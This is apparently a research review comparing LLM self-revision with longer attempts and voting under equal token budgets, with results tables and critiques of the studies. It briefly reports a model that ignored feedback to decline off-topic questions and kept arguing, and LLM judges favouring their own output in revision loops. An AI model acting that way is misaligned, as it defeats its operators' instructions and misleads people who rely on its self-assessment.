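Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition mathematics problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, inserting "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They also report that flips (right answers made wrong) outnumber fixes (wrong answers made right) beyond about 7,000 tokens. Their counts cannot be right as described, because from 1,000 tokens onward they list 142 fixes and 31 flips, a net gain of 111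 problems on a 60-problem test. The accuracy figures suggest a plateau with a small decline at most.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) counted questions that a model answered correctly at one token budget but incorrectly at a larger one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of such questions reached 25.8% for Llama-3 8B and 23.2% for Llama-3.3 70B. Some of the later answers were wrong only because the software cut them off, but the share remained substantial without them. Most of the losses occurred at budgets of 1,024 tokens or more. The models were not revising a draft, so these figures don't measure how often self-correction makes a right answer wrong.

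Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus measures how often a second call fixes a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong, but only at a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. The software cut off the thinking in 650 of the 1,319 first answers and 546 of the revisions. Some answers may therefore have changed because of where the thinking stopped rather than what the model concluded about its draft. A larger budget would cut off fewer responses, so it could improve the results without making the model better at finding errors.

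A proper test would also need many wrong answers. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, only the other 100 can be used to estimate *f*. At a fix rate of 18%, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a modest effect of the thinking budget.

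## Is revising better than a longer first attempt or several attempts?

On mathematics problems, when each method gets the same number of tokens, revising a draft usually does no better than one longer attempt or a vote among several attempts, and it often does worse. In one study of stronger models, repeated revision beat a single long attempt, but the long attempt may have had a smaller token budget.

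Fix and flip counts show whether a second pass improves an answer, but not whether using the same tokens another way would work better. A model that uses 2,000 tokens each on a draft, feedback and a revision could instead use those 6,000 tokens on one longer attempt, or on three separate attempts and a vote.

### Several attempts and a vote

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Iliya Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods with self-consistency, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models have no separate thinking span. Each answered 150 school-level questions from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500.

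The comparison uses a curve that shows the accuracy of self-consistency against the number of tokens generated. For every question, the model writes 16 independent solutions. To estimate the accuracy of a vote among four, the software draws four of the 16 at random, takes their most common answer and adds up their tokens. It repeats this 200 times, and does the same for other numbers of solutions from one to 16. Straight lines join the measured points. Mirzaei then reads the curve at the average number of tokens each competing method generates, including those in critiques.

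For example, Self-Refine with three rounds of feedback solved 66.7% of MATH-500 problems on the 7B model, using an average of 2,627 tokens per problem. The model could generate about five independent solutions with that many tokens, and the curve for independent solutions shows 73.0% accuracy at that budget, 6.3 points higher.

Self-consistency was significantly better in ten of 36 such comparisons and significantly worse in none, after correcting for the number of methods in each combination of model and benchmark. With a stricter correction across all 36, only two of those differences remain significant, one for a version of Reflexion on the 7B model and one for a method in which the 3B model picks the best of its own eight solutions. The margin of error was typically about five points either way, so the methods could still have small benefits. But in all 18 comparisons where a model had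 to judge or rewrite its own work, the method scored below the curve.

The results for Self-Refine show why it lost.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at Self-Refine's cost | Tokens, one attempt | Tokens, Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 292 | 1,784 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 566 | 3,467 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 295 | 1,436 |
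| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 550 | 2,705 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 291 | 1,374 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 543 | 2,627 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single attempt but used five to six times as many tokens. Revision did little harm here, but it lost the comparison because it gained nothing from tokens that could have gone to several more attempts.

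Reflexion failed in a different way. The model judges its own answer, then writes a reflection and tries again only if it decides the answer is wrong. The 1.5B model approved all 300 of its answers, although 26% of those on GSM8K and 54% of those on MATH-500 were wrong or incomplete. The experiment therefore measured a single attempt followed by a short approval, which used little compute and made Reflexion look like one of the better methods. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 problems. When Mirzaei forced three rounds of reflection on every question, the results were 4.2 to 10.1 points below the curve.

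The software cut off every output at 1,024 tokens, which hurts a single solution more than a vote because a vote can succeed even if only some of its solutions finish. On the 109 MATH-500 problems where the 7B model gave a readable answer with every method, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. However, the comparison counts only the tokens the model writes. A model that revises must also read earlier drafts and critiques, so counting input tokens would make revision look worse.

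### One longer attempt

*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Its "reflection" method is a version of the Self-Refine loop, in which one round takes three model calls and two rounds take five. Each call had a thinking budget of 0, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

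The table compares reflection with a single attempt that had the same total amount of thinking. The rows for 10,000 and 20,000 tokens use two rounds of reflection, and the others use one.

| Model | Total thinking tokens | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, reflection | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,000 | 63.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
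| | 10,000 | 53.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| | 12,000 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| | 20,000 | 73.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| | 24,000 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6,000 | 43.3% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| | 10,000 | 53.3% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| | 12,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| | 20,000 | 60.0% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| | 24,000 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
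| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| | 10,000 | 53.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| | 12,000 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| | 20,000 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| | 24,000 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Reflection scored lower than one long attempt in 24 of the 30 comparisons, the same in three and higher in three. Any single comparison is weak evidence, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The AIME 2025 scores are all multiples of 6.7, which suggests that the test included only 15 problems from that year. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, although the comparisons reuse the same few problems.

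Compared with a single call given the same thinking budget as each reflection call, reflection raised Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 4, but lowered the DeepSeek model's by 10. The two Qwen3 models would usually have gained more from doing the same total amount of thinking in one attempt. With thinking switched off, one round of reflection let each Qwen3 model solve one more problem on each test.

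The software in this study enforced minimum thinking budgets by inserting "Wait". Repeated insertions can lower accuracy, so this probably hurt the long attempts more than the short calls. The token count also leaves out the visible text of the feedback. Both choices favor reflection, so they are unlikely to explain its poor results.

Reflection did better against voting, scoring higher in 11 comparisons, lower in 15 and the same in four. For the Qwen3 models alone, it scored higher in ten and lower in seven. One round of reflection uses as many calls as a vote among three attempts, and two rounds use as many as a vote among five, with the same budget for each call. Iacobacci and colleagues warn that formatting problems may have spoiled some of the votes. Even so, reasoning models seem to lose less by revising than the ordinary models in *Sample More, Reflect Less*.

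In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used a larger set of problems and counted the tokens the model actually read and wrote. They gave Qwen3-4B a limit of 4,096 tokens for its first attempt at each MATH-500 problem, and up to 4,096 more for a second call. In "active verification", they use the second call to ask the model to check its answer in at least two ways, such as substituting it back into the problem, and to keep the answer if the checks pass or repair it otherwise. In the selective version, a small trained classifier selects which answers to check.

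| Method on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| Always continue the attempt | 72.0% | 8,007 | 3.6% |
| Always verify | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Verify selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |

Verification raised accuracy by about 17 points over the short first attempt, but doubling the limit on the first attempt achieved practically the same accuracy with 28% fewer tokens than selective verification and 37% fewer than verifying everything. The longer attempt and selective verification differed by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error.

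On GSM8K, selective verification and the longer attempt also reached the same accuracy, 94.5%, but the longer attempt used fewer tokens on average (1,157 versus 1,335). Verifying every answer more than doubled token use and left accuracy at the initial 93.4%.

On CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, verification lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. It corrected about 7.5% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 7.8% of the right ones, based on the published figures. Accuracy fell because these rates were almost equal and there were more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones. A vote among five attempts raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as much compute as a single attempt. Dip and colleagues did not try a longer first attempt on this test.

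### Repairing answers that ran out of room

Most of the apparent self-correction in this experiment is the model finishing incomplete work. The 4,096-token limit cut off 227 of the 500 first attempts on MATH-500. The next table separates these from the attempts that finished.

| First attempts | Number | Accuracy before verification | Accuracy after verifying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, finished | 273 | 98.2% | 97.8% |
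| MATH-500, cut off | 227 | 11.9% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K, finished | 1,281 | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| GSM8K, cut off | 38 | 15.8% | 52.6% |

The entire net gain on both benchmarks came from attempts that had hit the limit. The model used the extra room in a second call to reach an answer. A longer first attempt gives it the same room without making it read its own work and start a new reply.

The finished attempts are a better test of whether Qwen3-4B can find its own mistakes. On MATH-500 only five of them were wrong, too few to show much. On GSM8K 55 were wrong. Judging from the published totals, verification fixed at most two or three of those and changed about 15 right answers to wrong ones.

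Results at an intermediate limit confirm that it is important to give attempts enough tokens to finish. As the limit rose from 4,096 to 6,144 and then 8,192 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 59% to 68% and then 76%, and the share of attempts cut off fell from 45% to 32% and then 23%. Doubling the limit raised the average number of tokens by only 19%, because many attempts finish well before the limit. It also reduced the number of short extra calls needed to extract an answer from unfinished reasoning. Since almost a quarter of attempts were still incomplete at 8,192 tokens, the single attempt might well have outperformed verification with a higher limit.

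Dip and colleagues therefore advise developers to adjust the first attempt's budget before adding a second call. They still consider selective verification useful where a system needs explicit checks or a record of why an answer changed. This may not require their classifier, because a simple formula using features such as the token count and whether the attempt hit its limit reached 75.9% on MATH-500.

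### Doubling the budget for a correction

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to testing the central question, because it keeps the first attempts the same and changes only the room for correcting them. Each of three reasoning models made 16 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. A small classifier picked out the attempts that were probably wrong, and the paper compared several methods of replacing them, each applied once. The score is the average accuracy of the resulting 16 answers over six mathematics benchmarks.

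| Method | What the model can see of its first attempt | Up to 8,192 new tokens | Up to 16,384 new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | A short note about it | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| SCoRe | All of it | not tested | 52.3% |
| AlphaOne | Nothing | 32.6% | 55.0% |
| CyclicReflex | Nothing | 35.7% | 57.2% |

Doubling the budget raised Reflexion's score by 11.7 points and those of AlphaOne and CyclicReflex by more than 20. AlphaOne and CyclicReflex start the problem again without the first attempt and insert words such as "wait" to encourage reflection along the way. With the larger budget, they did about as well as Reflexion, and both scored higher than SCoRe, the one method that shows the model its whole first attempt. The larger budget therefore seems to help mostly by giving the model enough tokens to solve the problem, whether or not it can see a draft, so Reflexion's gain is not strong evidence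 that a larger budget improves correction.

Jeon and colleagues give the same explanation for Reflexion, which rewrites the solution from the beginning and often runs out of tokens. The gain was largest for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose long reasoning was frequently cut off by the limit. Its average score with Reflexion rose from 31.8% to 52.2%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 43.9% to 49.3%. The first attempts were short of tokens too. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B used an average of about 7,680 tokens per attempt, so a large share of attempts must have reached the limit of 8,192.

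The researchers' own method, UPTURN, does better than all of these when tokens are scarce. It keeps the beginning of a failed attempt, discards the rest and adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." A small trained network chooses where to cut. This raised the average score to 59.8% with the smaller budget and 62.2% with the larger one. In a test with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, UPTURN was more accurate than 32 ordinary attempts and used 36% fewer tokens.

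UPTURN's advantage also depends on the token limit for each attempt. With 8,192 tokens, it beat ordinary attempts by 14 to 30 points. With 24,576 tokens, ordinary attempts matched or slightly beat it on both Qwen3 models, though it still led by seven points on the DeepSeek model. The main comparison also favors UPTURN because it averages the accuracy of separate answers, so the ordinary method gains nothing from making 32 attempts instead of 16. Taking a vote among the answers could have let the additional attempts raise its score.

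### Total tokens and waiting time

The best evidence for revision comes from a Meta paper, *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, in which Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME. (Lovish Madaan, the first author, is not the Madaan of the Self-Refine paper.) In their "sequential refinement", the model solves the problem and then repeatedly tries to improve its solution. Each call includes the previous solution but not the thinking behind it. They prompt the model to treat the solution as unverified and to find a better answer "without starting from scratch".

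The study also tests a method called Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR). The model first writes several drafts at the same time, then uses a summary of them, or a few selected drafts, to write better ones. After one or more such rounds, it writes a single final answer.

| o3-mini, at a stated budget of 49,000 tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Sequential refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
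| PDR | 86.7% | 82.9% |

These averages come from 16 runs of each problem, so they vary less than results from single runs. Even so, the gains from sequential refinement amount to solving only about one more problem out of 30.

The 49,000 tokens are a sequential budget, and the study defines this separately from the total:

```
sequential budget = input + output tokens of the calls that lead,
                    one after another, to the final answer
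total budget      = input + output tokens of all calls
```

If a model writes 16 drafts of 10,000 tokens in parallel and then uses 10,000 more to combine them, it generates 170,000 tokens in total but only about 20,000 in sequence. The sequential count indicates how long a user waits, and the total indicates how much computing the answer needs. PDR's lead at 49,000 sequential tokens therefore came with a much larger total. When both methods used 442,000 tokens in total, PDR scored 90.6% on AIME 2024 and sequential refinement scored 90.4%. PDR's benefit was a shorter wait, because it generated only 172,000 of those tokens in sequence.

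This distinction can't explain why sequential refinement beat one long attempt, because neither method writes drafts in parallel, so each method's sequential budget equals its total budget. A difference in token allowances is a more likely reason. The 49,000 figure matches three calls with 16,384 thinking tokens each, so it seems to count the tokens the model was allowed to use, not those it used. But the longest output the study describes for one o3-mini call is 26,624 tokens. Unless the researchers extended the long attempt in some way they don't mention, it had little more than half the allowance of the revisions.

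If so, truncation could have contributed to this result too. The limit for o3-mini covered its whole output, so if the model was still thinking at the limit, the attempt would have given no answer. The study does not report how often this happened. In its results against total tokens, sequential refinement was the most efficient of the three methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and PDR was the most efficient for o3-mini. These results show that more calls can continue to raise accuracy after a single call has reached its maximum length, but not that revision makes better use of the same tokens.

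*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, with the same claim about matched sequential budgets. It does not compare its method with an ordinary vote, which would be a strong competitor on that measure because sixteen parallel attempts take about as long as one, so a vote among them has the sequential budget of a single attempt. Iacobacci and colleagues used a similar method in their AIME tests, and the results suggest that combining separate drafts can be worthwhile even at equal total thinking. With 24,000 thinking tokens, three attempts and a call to consolidate them did as well as one long attempt in three of six cases and better in the other three. Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 with this method and 66.7% with one attempt.

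In the Meta study, a larger token budget per call also helped some models more than others. With PDR and a shared summary, increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 8,192 to 24,576 tokens per call raised its score from 83.1% to 88.8% on AIME 2024 and from 66.9% to 87.7% on AIME 2025. A similar increase in o3-mini's output limit changed its scores by less than one point, but o3-mini ran at medium effort throughout and may not have used the extra tokens. As in the other experiments, the larger budget applied to the drafts as well as the revisions, so some of Gemini's gain must come from better drafts.

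### Stronger and weaker models

Differences in model strength probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the AIME tests by Iacobacci and colleagues, reflection scored an average of 2 points lower than one long attempt for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models. The gap was 7 points for Qwen3-4B and 14 for the DeepSeek model. If this trend holds, a model as capable as o3-mini might score no lower by revising.

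A stronger model could have an advantage because it is better at ignoring a bad draft. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues tested this by passing only wrong drafts to the next round of PDR. Accuracy fell sharply for both o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but much further for o3-mini. Asking for an error analysis before each revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AIME 2025, but made no consistent difference to Gemini's. The researchers conclude that Gemini already checks its drafts more reliably.

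Size alone did not have this effect among the ordinary models in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. On MATH-500, Self-Refine trailed the majority vote by 6.3 points on both the 1.5B and 7B models. The larger model was better at choosing among finished solutions. When asked to pick the best of eight, the 1.5B model scored 11.3 points below a majority vote over the same eight answers, while the 7B model scored only 1.3 points below. The 7B model did better mainly because it agreed with the majority more often. When its choice differed from the majority answer and one of the two was correct, it was usually the majority answer.

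None of these studies includes a model close to the strongest of late 2026. A test of such a model would need problems harder than AIME. It would also need to compare revision with a single longer attempt and with a vote among several attempts, each using as many tokens in total as all the revisions together.

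## Does revision help where there is no single right answer?

Revision usually doesn't help on tasks with no single right answer unless the model gets outside feedback on what its draft lacks. On a benchmark of essays, legal questions and other hard problems, none of 34 models gained more than three percentage points by revising on their own. When the same models received a list of the requirements they had missed, several then met nearly all of them.

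### A checklist in place of an answer key

For *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 problems in 11 domains from sources such as Korean university essay exams, the California Bar Exam and Humanity's Last Exam. About half the problems are in mathematics and statistics, 19% in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% in law.

Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For example, one problem is to write an essay analyzing hate crimes against Asian Americans using several short passages, and one of its checklist questions is whether the response identifies the phenomenon in the first passage. GPT-4.1 answers the checklist questions, and a response passes only if every answer is yes. Experts with doctorates considered 96% of sampled checklist questions appropriate, and GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with human ones 90% of the time.

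Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In the unaided condition, the prompt included an instruction to keep refining unless there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". This wording encourages changes, much as the leading prompts of 2023 did. In the guided condition, the prompt listed the checklist items the last version had missed.

| Model | Pass rate, first answer | Pass rate, unaided revision | Items met, first answer | Items met, unaided revision | Pass rate, guided revision |
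|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 58.6% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 95.5% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 65.9% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 44.8% | 34.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 11.5% | 30.1% |

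Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without guidance, but it gained just 1.8 points, or 18 problems out of 1,000. It also met slightly fewer checklist items after revising, so it completed some answers while making others worse.

DeepSeek-R1's revisions did more damage than its pass rate shows. Lee and colleagues report that the pass rate fell by 0.1 points, but it started at 8% and had little room to fall. The share of items the model met fell by about ten points. Most of that drop came with the second revision, which failed 43% of the items that the previous version had met.

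### Knowing what to fix

A model could fail to improve its answer because it can't find the faults or because it can't repair them. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist after their first answer, without marking the items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. Both models still had to write the missing material themselves, so they could evidently make many repairs that they had not attempted without the checklist.

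In another test, models received feedback on only half of the checklist items. They dealt with those items but still struggled with the rest, so the benefit came from the specific information in the feedback, not just from a prompt to try harder.

Both results suggest that models struggle mainly with finding the fault, but the guided scores probably overstate how well they can repair an answer, because the feedback is a reworded checklist and some items contain the solution. One ecology problem asks which three of eight groupings are correct, and a checklist item gives the answer as 1, 4 and 8. A model that receives this item can copy the numbers without understanding its error.

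The model also learns the grading criteria from the checklist. A sound essay can still omit a point from the reference answer, and rereading the essay might not reveal the omission. A fairer comparison would include the requirements in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did when they repeated a Self-Refine experiment.

GPT-5's relatively low guided score may instead be due to empty or unfinished replies, since the experiment limited output to 10,000 tokens, probably including the thinking. With guidance, 79.0% of GPT-5's final answers passed, and its final answers met 81.1% of items on average, so the failed answers met only about a tenth of their items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers met about 70%. Some of GPT-5's gain from unaided revision could also come from first answers that reached the token limit.

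### Results from 2026 models

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and included fresh attempts as a control. One part of the study used 30 tasks in specialized domains, each with a grading rubric. Models had up to five attempts at each task. The table shows how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt, with results from five models combined.

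| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Starting again fixed more than a third of the models' failures, and a critique written without the rubric did no better. This is stronger evidence against unaided revision than the RefineBench result, because RefineBench has no fresh attempts for comparison. A critique informed by the rubric doubled the repair rate.

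Claude Opus 4.7 passed none of the 30 tasks on its first attempt. When it could see the rubric and wrote its own critiques, it passed half of them within five attempts, so the critique did not have to come from a stronger model. With independent attempts, no model passed more than about 14%.

A model can fail to fix a fault even after feedback identifies it. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions across four benchmarks. It judged that 22% satisfied none of the feedback, 34% satisfied some and 44% satisfied all. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. It was told that it should have declined, but in each revision it kept arguing the point and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions.

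Even revisions that satisfied all of the feedback often failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. This happened more often in tasks with many separate requirements than in coding. When a model rewrites an entire essay that has ten requirements, it can break any of them.

A bare failure notice also helped more on coding than on the specialized tasks. On two coding benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it saw its failed attempts than when it made each attempt independently. On the specialized tasks, the same notice added about one point on average across six models. A programmer can often work out why code failed by tracing what it does, but an essay marked as a failure could have fallen short in almost any way.

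### Reasoning models and longer thinking

Reasoning models did somewhat better than other models at unaided revision. The table shows the average of the changes that Lee and colleagues report between the first and last answers.

| Type of model | Number | Change in pass rate | Change in items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without thinking | 13 | −0.8 points | −4.4 points |
| Open reasoning models | 10 | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
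| Proprietary reasoning models | 11 | +1.2 points | +0.9 points |

All 13 models without thinking met fewer items after revising, so thinking may help mainly by keeping revision from making the output worse, as it did for some of the Qwen-3 models that edited their own translations. But the models with and without thinking also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one with thinking and one without, are a closer match. Revision raised the thinking version's pass rate by 1.4 points and lowered the other's by 1.6. But the version without thinking started higher and still led after revision, 19.3% to 17.4%, so a developer who compared only the gains from revision would choose the worse system.

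Lee and colleagues also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Pro could think. It scored higher with longer thinking, but at every thinking length its scores rose little from one revision to the next. The thinking length seems to have applied to the first answer too, so the higher scores could come mostly from better first answers.

DeepSeek-R1's thinking shrank by 69.7% after its first answer, and phrases associated with checking and correction became much rarer. In one example, its thinking on the third turn mostly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent and needed no real changes.

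### Exceptions in law and competition mathematics

Unaided revision worked better in law. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose by 7.8 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, or about 11 and 7 of the 142 legal problems. Bar exam questions often require a candidate to identify many separate issues, so a second pass may help a model notice one it first missed. That explanation is untested, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, revising poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics.

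The conference version of *RefineBench* (2026) reports that revision also raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on AIME 2024 by 13.4 points, compared with 0.6 on MATH-500 and 0.8 on RefineBench. The AIME gain is only four more correct answers. If the same 10,000-token limit applied, the model may not have finished some of those four answers on its first attempt, as in the equal-cost experiments on mathematics.

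### Revising compared with a thinking budget

Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared revision directly with thinking budgets. They tested ten models with zero, one or three rounds of "reflection", in which they prompted the model to go over its answer again. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they also tested thinking budgets of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Of the four tasks, mathematics and sentiment classification have a single right answer, while in translation and writing database queries in SQL, differently worded outputs can be equally good.

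| Task | Sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reflection | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100 problems | 74% at first, 86% after one round, 88% after three | 93% with 4,096 tokens, less than one round of reflection with 1,024 |
| SQL queries | Questions on 5 databases | Relative gains of 2.3% after one round and 5.6% after three | Both budgets worse than three rounds, but faster and cheaper |
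| Sentiment of film reviews | 100 reviews | Small gain | Both budgets similar to one round |
| Translation | 200 examples in 15 language pairs | Small gain | Best result of any Claude setup with 4,096 tokens |

The larger thinking budget did better than reflection in mathematics and translation, but reflection did better in SQL. Butler and colleagues never combined reflection with a larger thinking budget, so the experiment does not show whether thinking improves revision.

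Results for the other models varied by task. Reflection made three of the four Amazon Nova models worse at translation. In SQL, most models had mixed results or got worse. Showing the model its query's output changed the average score by less than half a point compared with reflection alone. The model can see from the output what the query returned, but not whether that was what the user wanted.

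The samples are too small to distinguish reliably between close scores. With 100 problems, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the third round's two-point advantage over the first could easily be due to chance. Butler and colleagues report that nearly all differences in mathematics were statistically significant, but their test treats 100 resamplings of the same answers as new data, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are.

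The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Amazon sells the Nova models and the Bedrock service on which the experiments ran, and it earns more when customers make extra calls. The researchers recommend Nova Micro with reflection for mathematics on a tight budget. They also report several results unfavorable to Nova, including the losses in translation.

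### What the 220% gain measures

The study's most striking result is a 220% gain in mathematics by Nova Micro, one of Amazon's smallest models, which went from 22% correct to 71% after one round of reflection. Elsewhere in the paper, Butler and colleagues report that the same model went from 30% to 64%, which would be a gain of 113%. They do not explain the difference.

Most of the gain probably comes from a change in the instructions. The first prompt contains an instruction to give the answer in answer tags, but only the reflection prompt contains one to think step by step. A small model that answers immediately will get many competition problems wrong, and it might have solved them at the first attempt if the first prompt had also included the step-by-step instruction.

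The other tasks fit this explanation. The SQL prompt included instructions to reason from the start, and reflection added little there. The sentiment prompt limited the output to the label, and Nova Micro's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% once the reflection prompt allowed it to reason.

Formatting could also have contributed. If the software could not find or read the answer in a first reply, it would have counted a correct solution as wrong, and the second prompt reminds the model again to state its answer. Some first replies may also have been cut off, since the experiments used each model's default settings, but long replies are less likely when the prompt doesn't ask for working. Butler and colleagues do not report how many first replies were unreadable or unfinished.

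They report that reflection never made a right answer wrong in mathematics for any of the models whose changes they tracked, which is unusual among studies of self-correction. This may be because the second call was mostly the model's first real attempt to work through the problem. A rerun with "think step by step" in both prompts would show how much of the gain comes from revision.

### Marketing text at Zalando

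Butler and colleagues also tested reflection on a system that adapts marketing text for Lounge by Zalando, the company's shopping club, to different European countries. The text has to follow local rules, such as those on formal pronouns and the legal terms for a sale. An LLM judge gave feedback between rounds, so this is revision with a separate critic.

Three experienced copywriters compared texts without knowing which ones the system had revised, and listed violations of the guidelines.

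| Language | Issues without reflection | Issues with reflection | Judge's score without reflection | Judge's score with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 384 | 46 | 61% | 62% |
| Spanish | 49 | 30 | 49% | 50% |
| German | 15 | 0 | 38% | 47% |

The judge's score is the share of cases in which it rated the system's text at least as good as a copywriter's. The judge agreed with the experts only in favoring reflection, although Butler and colleagues say that its scores agree with the experts. Before revision, the judge gave its highest score to French, where the experts found by far the most issues, and its lowest to German, where they found the fewest. After revision, its French score barely rose, while the number of issues fell by 88%.

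The expert results are the best evidence in the study that revision can help with open-ended writing. They are hard to generalize because the paper does not report the number of texts or whether a few repeated mistakes account for most of the 384 issues. For example, the same wrong pronoun could appear in every French message, and one piece of feedback might correct it throughout.

### Who judges the revision?

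Few studies can afford expert readers, so most use an LLM judge to decide whether a revision improved an open-ended answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of open-ended tasks, lists three known biases in such judges: they can favor longer text, text in a certain position in a comparison, or their own writing (self-preference).

Length bias is a particular concern when a judge compares a draft with its revision, because revisions often add material. A checklist makes the judge less sensitive to style, but may not make it less sensitive to length. In RefineBench, a model can satisfy a missed item by adding a paragraph, and the pass rate doesn't drop if the essay becomes repetitive or disorganized. Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% therefore shows that its final answers contained the required points, but not that they were well written. The judge in the Qwen-3 translation study could also have favored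 longer text.

Self-preference matters most when a model judges its own work or compares it with someone else's. If an outside judge favors a model's writing, it will probably favor both the draft and the revision, and much of the bias will cancel out in the comparison. In RefineBench, GPT-4.1 graded its own answers and still gave its revisions a lower pass rate than its first answers.

A model's bias toward its own output may not cancel out when the model scores each new version in a revision loop. Wenda Xu and colleagues found in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that self-refinement amplifies self-bias in translation, constrained writing and reasoning, as cited by Guey and Bougault (2026) in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. A model in such a loop could keep approving changes that an independent reader would not consider improvements.

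Guey and Bougault tested whether models also resist corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or writing entirely in capitals. For drafts that broke an instruction, they found a small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. They then offered the edit to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and to a model from another family.

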